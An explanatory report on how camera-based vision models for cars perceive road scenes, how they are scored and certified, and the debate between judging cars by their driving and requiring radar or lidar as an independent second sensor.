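# Trust in camera-based road-scene understanding: failures, tests and evidence for approval

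## What road-scene vision models do and who decides whether they may be used

Road-scene understanding means working out from sensor data what is on and around the road and where it is. Many cars do much of this with cameras and a 2D vision model, a neural network that labels what camera images show in the image plane, by pixel or by box. The labels feed functions that brake for pedestrians, keep the car in its lane or, in some vehicles, do all of the driving. Engineers train the network on labelled images instead of writing rules for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post. They therefore have to test how it behaves on other images, and an authority deciding whether the car may use public roads also has to rely on testing.

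### One frame, from lens to brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a town street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Light from the scene passes through a lens onto an image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements that measure brightness but not colour. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe how the camera turns this light into an image. Filters over the grid let the sensor record colour, usually in blocks of one red, one blue and two green elements, though car cameras often use variants with clear elements. Many sensors read the grid line by line, so the bottom of a frame can be captured slightly later than the top. A street with low sun and deep shadow has a wider range of brightness than an ordinary sensor can record, so automotive sensors often merge several exposures or combine several elements per pixel.

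An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, reduces the number of brightness levels per pixel, corrects tone and noise, and crops or scales the picture. Software also uses the finished picture to set the exposure of later ones, so exposure lags behind changes in light. When a car leaves a tunnel, for example, the first bright frames are taken with settings chosen for the dark. Many of these processing steps differ between manufacturers, so the same network receives different pictures of the same street depending on the camera.

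The network then can do any of three tasks, and often does several at once. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class such as road, car or person, and the pixels of one class form a mask. Two pedestrians who overlap in the image therefore form a single patch of "person". Object detection draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold the developer sets. Single-image depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance.

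A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. It smooths their jitter, keeps track of an object when the detector misses it for a frame or two, and calculates speed from the change in distance over time. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision, here about 2.2 seconds. The planner compares that time with its limits and commands the brakes. Waiting for several consistent frames reduces false alarms, but the car keeps moving closer in the meantime, by 2.3 metres over five frames at 30 frames a second.

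Some newer systems instead use an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor data into driving actions without separately specified perception and planning stages. An examiner may find no segmentation mask or bounding box to check.

### From image position to distance

A bounding box shows an object's direction but not how far away it is. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, call estimating depth from one image ill-posed because scenes of different scale can produce identical images. They distinguish relative depth, which gets the order and proportions of distances right, from metric depth, which gives distances in real units and which a planner needs to decide when to brake.

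A system can estimate distance from an image by assuming the object's real size. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) gives the formula D = f × H / h, where D is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the real height and h the height in the image in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult of 1.70 metres who fills 57 pixels is 30 metres away. A child of 1.20 metres would fill the same 57 pixels at 21 metres, so a system that assumed an adult would place the child nine metres too far away.

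Another way to estimate distance uses the point where the object meets the road. *Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (2019) assumes a flat road and a known camera height, and calculates the distance from the gap between the bottom edge of the box and the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres up, with the same focal length, a gap of 50 pixels means 30 metres and a gap of 25 pixels means 60. The error grows with the square of the distance, so an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by about 0.6 metres at 30 metres and 2.4 metres at 60. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, derive this relationship for fixed monitoring cameras and test their corrections for it in simulation, but the geometry is the same behind a windscreen. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021)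 finds quadratic growth even with perfect calibration, for both single cameras and stereo pairs.

The road-contact method is also sensitive to the car's own pitch. The *Typography-Based* framework of 2026 puts the error from a 2-degree pitch at more than 10% at typical following distances, but the error can be much larger. In the example above, an uncorrected nose-down pitch of 2 degrees would change the pedestrian's estimated distance from 30 metres to about 100. The system therefore has to keep estimating its pitch as the car brakes and rides over bumps. Pitch has little effect on methods that rely on a known size. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) calculates an error of 0.14% at 3 degrees.

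Learned depth networks replace these assumptions with patterns from training data, and scale remains their weak point. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, ran 11 recent models on 4,406 everyday images and counted an image as failed if the model got fewer than half of its pixels roughly right in metres. The best result was a failure rate of 7.7%. In 78.8% of all failures, the model got the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong. These figures do not carry over to driving, because the images most models failed on came largely from two datasets, one of which contains many table tops. On KITTI, a driving dataset, one leading model failed on 0.3% of images when it had the camera's exact optical data. A moving car also has information that a single photograph lacks, such as its own measured speed and views from overlapping cameras.

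### How developers score a model

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in either. Suppose each mask has 1,000 pixels and they share 800. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,000 − 800 = 1,200 pixels, so the score is 800/1,200, or 0.67. Developers generally average the score over classes, which keeps the large area of road from outweighing the small area of people. Within the class "person", though, people who cover more pixels still affect the score more. A pedestrian at 10 metres covers nine times as many pixels as the same pedestrian at 30, so a model can miss the distant one with little effect on its score.

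For detection, a box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true box reaches a set value, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. If a street scene test contains 100 pedestrians and the model draws 90 boxes, of which 80 are correct, precision is 0.89 and recall is 0.80. The other 10 boxes are false detections, and the model missed 20 pedestrians. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the model detect more of those 20 but also adds false detections, for which the car may brake. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. A perfect score is 1.

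However, a car on the road runs at one confidence threshold, so two detectors with equal average precision can differ in how many people they miss in use. The score is also the same whether or not a missed person stood in the car's path. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in training, where standard methods give each example equal weight although some errors would do far more harm than others.

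### Broken components and inadequate ones

Car safety engineering developed around faults such as failed chips, broken wires and programming mistakes, which the standard ISO 26262 covers. A vision model can miss a pedestrian even when every chip and line of code works as intended. ISO (2022) published a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system that works as built but is not good enough. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives the example of direct sunlight blinding a camera. Another document, ISO/PAS 8800, addresses AI components.

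The two standards can give different results for the same function. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a hands-off motorway function that switches itself on when perception wrongly reports a suitable road. Under ISO 26262, the function needed only ordinary quality management because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis of the same event found that it could cause severe injuries and that drivers could not always control it easily, so the team had to assess the remaining risk.

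ISO 21448 also describes a causal chain from a weakness in the system to a hazard and possible injury. If the pedestrian in our example now has a low sun behind her, the weakness is the detector's poor recall for dark figures against a bright background, perhaps because its training images contained few of them. This weakness usually does no harm, but a triggering condition turns it into a wrong output. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes the missed object in the triggering condition, which here is the glare together with this pedestrian in this coat. The wrong output is a missing box or one whose confidence falls below the threshold. If the error lasts until the tracker has no earlier detections left to carry forward, the planner holds the car's speed. The hazard is the car's failure to brake for a person. Whether injury follows depends on the rest of the scene, including whether a driver brakes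 or the pedestrian jumps back.

A fault in a vision model does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop for a different sign with the same meaning, so the car still stops. They also point out that very different triggers can lead to the same wrong output and call for different remedies, so "it misses pedestrians" is too coarse a diagnosis to act on. ISO distinguishes a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour directly from one that does so only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere in the system. A blind spot in the camera network is the first kind if the camera alone triggers braking, and the second if a working radar would also have triggered it.

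### Who is driving, and where

How much rides on the vision model depends on whether a human is watching the road. ISO 21448 takes over the six levels of the engineering body SAE International:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
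| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Driver assistance here means Level 2, in which the system steers and controls speed but a human must supervise it constantly. Driverless operation begins at Level 4, where the system must also cope when something goes wrong. Emergency braking is not a separate level because cars at any level may have it, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

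In driver assistance, the driver is the last safeguard against the system's errors, but an unreliable one. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) recounts a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a car drove into an overturned truck on a motorway. Preliminary studies suggested that the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the picture and that the driver may have relied too heavily on the system. A driverless car has no driver to correct such a miss, so the error directly affects whether the car brakes.

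The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the maker designed the system. The domain determines what the maker has to prove. For example, a system whose domain includes low sun must detect pedestrians in it, while a system whose domain excludes low sun must recognise the condition and hand over control or stop. Abrecht and colleagues caution that such a description stays coarse. Nobody can list every combination of clothing, texture and light that falls within "daytime, urban, dry".

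### Who gives permission

In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. This is called type approval, and the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system is an example. American makers self-certify, meaning they declare that their vehicles comply with the rules, and the regulator investigates defects afterwards. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that a worldwide rule for driverless systems has to fit both arrangements.

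On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted global rules for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require driving at least as good as a competent human's, audited safety management, credible test environments and monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs lists the version for type approval as UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The dates may apply to different legal texts in the package.

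A standard of "no unreasonable risk" does not specify what should convince an authority that a camera-based vision model meets it. Some think the authority should judge the whole car by how it drives on test tracks, in simulation and in traffic, regardless of how the network works internally. Others argue that cameras share too many weaknesses to check one another, and want radar or lidar (laser ranging) as an independent check. A third group wants a safety case for the vision model itself, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the network is safe enough for its stated use.

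## The view that a car should be judged by how it drives

Some people would judge the complete car by how it drives, because whether a pedestrian who steps off the kerb gets hurt depends on what the car does, and only indirectly on how its software labels her. Driving examiners already judge learners by their driving, without needing to know how a learner's brain picks out a cyclist. Companies that build end-to-end driving models have the strongest reason to hold this view, because their cars may contain no separate perception stage to examine. At a vision conference in October 2025, Tesla's head of AI said in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) that engineers could prompt the company's network for many other outputs, but that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions".

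### One network in place of several

In a modular system, one program finds objects, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path and a fourth steers and brakes. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers like this arrangement because each module has a clear technical goal and its failures are fairly easy to interpret. But a detector can score well on measures that have little to do with planning, and the planner gets only a summary of the scene. Suppose the detector gives our pedestrian in low sun a confidence of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The detector then leaves the pedestrian out of what it sends to the planner, whereas a human driver who half-saw something would ease off the accelerator. A network that carries image information all the way through to the brakes can, in principle, learn to slow down in the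 same situation.

Elluswamy's other objection to modules is that nobody can write down everything people want from a driver. He showed a Tesla crossing into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Rules against entering that lane and against driving through puddles would conflict here, and the right choice depends on how far ahead the road is visibly clear. Erez Dagan, president of the British developer Wayve, told Auto Express that his company likewise skips the full description of the surroundings that other developers build first.

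The simplest way to train such a network is behaviour cloning, which uses recordings of human driving. The network receives the images and outputs, say, a steering angle and an acceleration. A training program then adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) to bring those outputs closer to what the human did. Guan and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this method. First, the same image of a junction can call for a left or right turn, so developers also give the network the route. Second, a small error takes the car to a position that careful drivers seldom occupy. The network has few examples of such positions, so errors tend to compound.

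Developers therefore also train networks to recover from mistakes. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) let small steering networks drive in a simulator. Whenever a network left its lane, a conventional path-following controller supplied the correct steering, which the team added to the training data before the next round. Other teams use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the network for the results of its own driving.

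The same build-up of errors makes some tests misleading. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive and compares the network's proposed path with the one the human took. The network's mistakes have no consequences because the next image is the same whatever it proposes. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the car follows the proposed path, so mistakes affect what the network sees next. Guan and colleagues consider open-loop scores limited evidence of safe driving, and Elluswamy warned that a model with excellent open-loop performance may not drive well. This supports the behavioural view, because even a frame-by-frame comparison with a good human driver is no substitute for letting the car drive.

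The two designs differ less than the companies' marketing suggests. Many end-to-end models keep internal maps of objects or occupied space that are trained together with the planner. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published a model called EMMA that turns raw camera data into planned paths, detected objects and road layout.

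### What a pixel score means without a perception module

An authority might require an intersection over union of at least 0.8 for the class "person". This makes sense for a modular car whose planner works from the mask, because a bad mask can lead to a bad manoeuvre. But if the developer of an end-to-end car adds a segmentation output to satisfy the rule, steering and braking may come from a different branch of the network. The car could then drive at a pedestrian despite a perfect mask, or stop well short of her despite a ragged one. In the February talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that engineers can attach such outputs during training and detach them afterwards, so a maker could pass the test with a component that never runs on the road. The requirement is more relevant where the planner uses the intermediate outputs, even if engineers have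 trained everything together.

Auxiliary outputs are still useful. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some methods train the network on detection, segmentation and depth as side tasks to make driving more robust and easier to interpret. The outputs also help engineers find the cause of a mistake. Elluswamy explained that if a car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether the network had the geometry wrong.

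Elluswamy (2026) went further in a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, at a workshop in June 2026. He asked "what is the proof?" and answered that developers can make guarantees about rare situations by checking these "reasoning traces". That claim is too strong, because engineers who see the pedestrian in the auxiliary output still do not know that the brakes depend on that output. If the output misses her, though, they have good reason to suspect that the driving branch lacks her too.

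Perception outputs matter more when another program acts on them. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a checker that compares each proposed command with explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe alternative. In tests on rare scenes, it cut critical collisions by up to 53% without retraining the driving model. But the checker works only with models that expose their scene information, so an authority that relied on it would still have to check whether that information is correct.

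The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has run into the same difficulty with existing rules. *ADAS L2 developments*, a set of slides from June 2026 (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), gives two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet every requirement of UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. Such a system "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits", and traditional tests run into problems of repeatability. The puddle illustrates the first reason, because a fixed limit on crossing the centre line would penalise sensible driving. The repeatability problems probably arise because the light and the car's position change slightly between runs on a test track, so even a network that always gives the same answer to the same pixels will never receive the same pixels twice.

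RDW's response includes what the slides call a "driving behaviour exam" and a check of real-world performance against the intention behind a test case. The authority also audits the maker's organisation, reviews its safety concept and assesses its simulation tools, under an exemption procedure for new technology.

### The case for cameras alone

Judging a car by how it drives is compatible with using sensors other than cameras. *Argus* (2025) describes end-to-end systems that also take in radar. But if only driving counts, the lack of a second sensor is not in itself a defect. Tesla argues both that a car should be judged by its driving and that it does not need a second sensor.

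When an audience member asked Elluswamy in February 2026 why he was so sure that cameras were enough, he replied by asking how the questioner had got there that day. The argument is that people drive with their eyes, on roads whose signs, markings and signals were designed to be seen. "It's actually not a sensor problem," he said. "It's an AI problem." In this view, camera images already contain the necessary information, and early self-driving teams needed other sensors only because their software could not extract it. Teslarati reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in 2021 that eight cameras and superhuman processing speed could make a car "dramatically safer than the average person".

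Human drivers show that vision can support good driving when a human brain interprets it, but not that a given camera and network extract enough information. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, whose company sells stereo vision, said that learned depth estimation is still prone to confusing a distant adult with a nearer child. Tesla can reply that its networks work from video, not single images, and that good driving would prove they extract enough. Human eyesight is therefore a reason to expect success, but the driving itself would still have to confirm it.

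The argument from fleet data is that cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, so every car can collect examples. Elluswamy said Tesla's fleet produces roughly 500 years of driving data a day, or about 4.4 million hours. Nearly all of it is routine, so Tesla does not collect everything. Small programs in the cars detect unusual cases, such as a school bus or a mismatch between what the model predicted and what happened, and Tesla trains on those.

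TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes an early round of this work under Andrej Karpathy, Elluswamy's predecessor. The team gathered a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. It wrote more than 200 triggers to catch likely errors, such as a disagreement between camera and radar. It also ran new networks in "shadow mode", where they processed live images in customers' cars without controlling the cars, and compared their output with the older network, the radar and the driver. After seven rounds of correcting and retraining, Karpathy judged the camera-only network good enough to drop radar, though radar data had helped to check the labels it learned from.

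Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla had first shipped its software in China without any Chinese training data, which he offered as evidence that such training generalises. He supported this with videos of cars on narrow mountain roads. Tesla chose the videos itself, so they show that its cars can manage such roads but not how often they do.

Fleet data also has limits that more cars do not remove. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, told IEEE Spectrum that the benefit of more data shrinks because some cases are unique, "and unique cases you can't train for". Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich added that occasionally missing a pedestrian is tolerable for automatic braking meant to back up a driver, but not for a car in full control. Karpathy conceded that general triggers do not represent the real kinds of error well, and that a person has to think of a case such as a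 tunnel exit first. Wayve fills some gaps with generated video because some scenes are too rare or dangerous to record, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

Musk objects that extra sensors cause mistakes as well as catching them. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote in August 2025, in a post that Teslarati quoted. For example, radar may pick up an echo from a metal gantry over the motorway while the cameras show a clear road. If the car acts on the radar, it may brake hard for nothing, and if its designers make it ignore such echoes, it may one day fail to brake for a stopped lorry. This is a real engineering problem, but removing the radar ends only the disagreement and leaves nothing to contradict the cameras when they are wrong. Musk also said sensor disagreement was why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways", but Futurism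 noted that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

### What happened when Tesla removed radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar, and warned of temporary limits on driver-assistance features, according to Electrek. The Model S and Model X followed in February 2022. Karpathy said Tesla dropped radar because the vision system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise".

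Safety bodies reacted at once when Tesla removed radar from some of its cars. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from these cars and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its highest award. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stopped listing them as having features such as automatic emergency braking. *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022) reported that the Institute then tested the cars without radar and was satisfied. Supporters of the behavioural view can fairly cite this as a case of a rating body doubting cars over a missing part and changing its mind after testing them, though its tests could cover only the situations it chose to stage.

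However, InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post investigation in which former employees, test drivers and safety officials described more crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar. Many of these recollections are anonymous, and no crash rates accompany them. NHTSA has since opened an investigation that covers nine crashes in poor visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), the agency asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for any validation in poor visibility from before or after the switch. Judging the switch by how the cars drive would require comparing their performance in poor visibility before and after it, and Tesla has not published such a comparison.

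### From observed driving to unobserved driving

An authority that approves a car based on how it drives assumes that the car will behave the same way in untested conditions. This is not a safe assumption for end-to-end models. *Argus* cites studies in which such systems committed violations even in scenarios included in their training, and the safety-guard paper reports that good performance on familiar routes does not carry over to rare ones.

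Ghalan and colleagues looked for failures between tested conditions. Their simulated car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane at 20 mph. They calculated from its speed and wheelbase that it could tolerate a steering error of about 0.84 degrees, assuming an error lasts just under two seconds. They then took pairs of images from the same spot, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended each pair in every proportion. They used the network's weights to calculate limits that its steering could not exceed anywhere in that range, rather than driving through each blend. The calculation covered 133 positions on one road, where testing just ten blends at each position would give 10<sup>133</sup> combinations.

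One network passed a check that covered only the captured conditions, even though its worst case was at an intermediate strength. The evidence is preliminary because the networks were tiny and only steered, and a blend of two pictures is not the same as thin fog. The method also requires the network's weights, so an examiner who only watches the car could not use it.

Tesla's own answer is to test the driving network in simulation. It has trained a second network to generate what all eight cameras would see after each action, and the driving network drives through the generated video. Engineers can replay old failures with new software, or make a neighbouring car suddenly cut in. The main question is whether the generated video is accurate in the details that matter for the test. In one replay that Elluswamy showed, the original stop sign had disappeared. He said the sign was not the important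 detail because the test concerned a pedestrian with a dog, and for that test he may be right. But both networks learn from the same data, so a kind of event missing from that data may be missing from the simulated tests too.

Wayve's position is more guarded. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that supports a "robust behavioral safety case". Wayve has also worked with the University of Warwick on a framework for testing the datasets used to train driving models. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes the framework as independent of the type of system. So at least one leading end-to-end developer offers evidence about training data as well as driving.

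### Whose driving is it?

Most of Tesla's evidence comes from driver assistance. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that over 10 billion miles, people using the company's Full Self-Driving system were twice as safe as people driving manually with active safety features. A human was responsible for correcting the system in nearly all of those miles, so the figure measures how safe the system and the human are together.

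Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and its alert drivers correct 999 in every 1,000. Another makes one every 100,000 km, but its drivers have grown complacent and correct only nine in ten. Both crash once every million kilometres, although without drivers the second would be a hundred times safer than the first. The crash rate under supervision therefore does not show which system is safer on its own. It may be a poor guide even to how safe a system and its driver are together, if drivers pay less attention as the system improves.

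To separate the two, an authority needs to know when drivers took over and what would have happened if they had not. Tesla has some of this information. For example, it added the pedestrian with the dog to its test collection because a driver intervened. The published safety figures are less useful. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, released by the Office of Senator Markey, senators wrote that Tesla's automatic reporting may miss crashes severe enough to destroy the car's data link, and asked whether the agency had independently checked the company's claims.

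Driverless operation avoids the problem, and by June 2026 Tesla was running a driverless service in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Those trips are direct evidence about the system, but only for the streets and conditions where Tesla lets it drive.

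## The view that a camera needs an independent second sensor

If the cameras of a driverless Tesla miss a pedestrian, no other sensor in the car can detect her. Waymo equips its robotaxis with cameras, radar and lidar so that one sensor can make up for the weaknesses of another. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems and is developing driverless ones, wants the radar and lidar to find every obstacle without any help from the cameras. Supporters of a second sensor can accept that cameras are usually enough for good driving, but they doubt that developers can make any one kind of sensor fail rarely enough for a car without a driver.

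### What each sensor measures

A camera collects whatever light reaches it, and software has to infer distance from the picture. Lidar and radar send out their own signals and measure distance. A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo. Light takes 0.2 microseconds to travel 30 metres and back, so an echo after that delay comes from something 30 metres away, whether it is an adult or a child. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way, and most car radars also measure an object's closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency.

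However, lidar and radar show less detail than a camera. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a research car that carried all three sensors, and the levels of detail in the table follow from those sensors' specifications.

| Sensor | Distance | Finest detail across the road at 30 m | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Inferred | About 2 cm | Darkness, glare, fog, rain, snow |
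| Lidar | Measured | About 10 cm | Fog, rain, snow, strong sunlight |
| Radar | Measured | About 47 cm | Echoes that bounce off several surfaces |

Droplets and snowflakes scatter a lidar's laser light, so the lidar misses some points. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) approximates this loss with P = e<sup>−αd</sup>, where P is the chance that the lidar registers a point at distance d, and α is larger in worse weather. If the lidar registers half of the points at 30 metres, it registers a quarter at 60 and an eighth at 90. Particles close to the car can also send back echoes that look like obstacles. In the foggy MUSES scenes, 22.3% of the labelled vehicles and people had no lidar echo, and 43.4% had fewer than ten.

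Radar works much better in bad weather, but conventional radars measure height poorly and may not distinguish a stationary car from the bridge above it. According to AEE Mobility's *Mobileye*, the company's newer imaging radar has finer vertical resolution to deal with such cases.

### How much a second channel adds

Suppose a camera channel, meaning the cameras and the software that finds objects in their images, misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a separate radar and lidar channel also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, multiplying the two rates shows that both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. To match that with cameras alone, a developer would have to cut the camera channel's miss rate by a factor of 1,000. Mobileye relies on this multiplication in its published safety methodology.

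Multiplying the two channels' miss rates underestimates how often both fail if they share causes of failure. Suppose each channel misses once in 1,000 cases, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause that affects both. That cause alone makes them fail together once in 10,000 cases, while their other misses coincide less than once in a million. The pair is ten times better than one channel, but a hundred times worse than the multiplied rate. If the developer then makes each channel ten times better but a tenth of the misses still have a shared cause, both fail once in 100,000 cases, compared with a multiplied rate of once in 100 million.

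Heavy rain can have this effect even if, during the rain, a miss in one channel makes a miss in the other no more likely. Suppose 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, where each channel misses one pedestrian in ten, and neither channel misses anyone in other weather. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Both miss the same pedestrian in one of every 100 encounters in heavy rain, or one in 10,000 across all weather. A maker that multiplied the two averages would get one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100. Rain and snow can also cover the sensors. MUSES reports that the camera's window and the lidar's cover had to be wiped regularly, even though both had a water-repellent coating.

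Training labels may also cause the camera and lidar networks to miss the same objects. If a developer trains both networks on objects that people marked in camera images, anyone the labellers could not make out counts as background for both. The MUSES annotators first labelled each scene from the camera image alone, then revised the labels using lidar, neighbouring frames, a clear-weather recording of the same place and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel. The revised labels contained about 1.5 times as many objects.

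### One picture of the world or two

Many developers use early fusion, in which one network combines the data from all the sensors before detecting objects on the road. This can pick up objects that separate channels would miss. In the low-sun example, the camera detector's confidence fell just short of its threshold, and a few lidar echoes might also be too little for a lidar detector to detect a person. A fused network can combine these two pieces of weak evidence, which separate channels would each discard.

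But a fused network can also come to depend on one sensor. *FuseAdapt* (Zhang and Tan, 2026) compared segmentation networks trained on camera, lidar and event-camera data from MUSES, then tested them with sensors removed. One network, MLE-SAM, had a mean intersection over union of 74.8 out of 100 with all three sensors and 69.7 with the camera alone. Without the camera it scored 5.6, so its lidar input could supplement the camera but not replace it. Zhang and Tan trained their own network with sensors randomly hidden so that it learned to work without them. Its score fell from 77.3 to 54.0 without the camera, a much smaller drop but still a large one.

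A working camera can also cause problems if its images are poor. In *UP-Fuse*, a 2026 paper on combining lidar and cameras, three fusion networks trained only on daytime scenes scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower at night than lidar-only versions of the same networks. They did worse because they mixed dark, uninformative images into good lidar data. The paper's own network, which estimates where the image is unreliable and gives it less weight there, had no such loss.

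Mobileye objects to early fusion on principle. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) calls the sensors in such a system complementary, because the car needs all of them to build its single model of the world. Mobileye instead develops separate camera and radar-lidar channels, each of which must detect everything that matters for driving. It ran one fleet of test cars on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. In April 2022, it presented its first prototypes with both channels in one car. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* calls the camera channel the backbone and says the radar-lidar channel lengthens the average time between failures.

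Mobileye also argues that separate channels need far less test data, tens of thousands of hours instead of millions. A tester can confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000 with a few thousand cases, but needs millions to confirm one in a million. This reduction depends on the channels failing independently. Testers can check that only with cars that carry both channels, because with separate fleets they can't count how often both would miss the same pedestrian at the same moment.

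### Cameras and several sensors on the same scenes

MUSES allows a direct comparison of sensors because every scene has data from all of them. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues recorded its 2,500 annotated scenes in Switzerland in 2022 and 2023, by day and night, in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The main task is panoptic segmentation, which is semantic segmentation that also separates individual objects, so two overlapping pedestrians count as two.

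The score, panoptic quality, is the sum of the intersection over union of all correctly matched segments, divided by the number of matches plus half the number of false and missed segments. If a scene has ten segments and a model matches eight with an average overlap of 0.8, misses two and adds two false ones, the score is 6.4 / (8 + 1 + 1) = 0.64, or 64 out of 100.

*DGFusion* (Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares a camera-only model, OneFormer, with its own four-sensor model. Both use the same type of image-processing network and the same final segmentation stage.

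| MUSES test scenes | Camera only | Camera, lidar, radar and event camera |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 58.3 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 53.7 | 58.9 |
| Rain | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Snow | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| Night, all weather | 47.8 | 59.0 |

The extra sensors helped in every condition, and by far the most at night. With them, the model scored slightly higher at night than the camera-only model in clear weather. Most of the benefit came from lidar. Across all conditions, the camera-only model scored 55.2, a version of DGFusion with only camera and lidar scored 60.2, and the full four-sensor model scored 61.0.

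The 2024 MUSES experiments, which used an older and simpler network, suggest that how much each added sensor helps depends on the conditions. At night, adding radar to the camera raised the score from 39.4 to 44.8, and adding lidar raised it to 48.0. In fog, the camera alone scored 46.5, and adding any one of the three other sensors raised the score to between 49.4 and 49.9, so lidar had almost no advantage over the others. This fits the physics, since fog affects a laser and darkness does not.

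More sensors do not guarantee a better result. HRFuser, an older fusion network in the DGFusion comparison, used all four sensors and scored 43.9 overall, below every camera-only model tested. Better camera networks may also reduce the benefit of adding sensors. Zhang and Tan started from a network that other researchers had pretrained on a large general collection of images. It reached a mean intersection over union of 75.0 with the camera alone and 77.3 with lidar and event camera added, a gain of 2.3 points. By the same measure, the four-sensor DGFusion was 6.7 points ahead of OneFormer. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and Tan used a different part of the dataset, left out radar and gave no separate results for night or fog.

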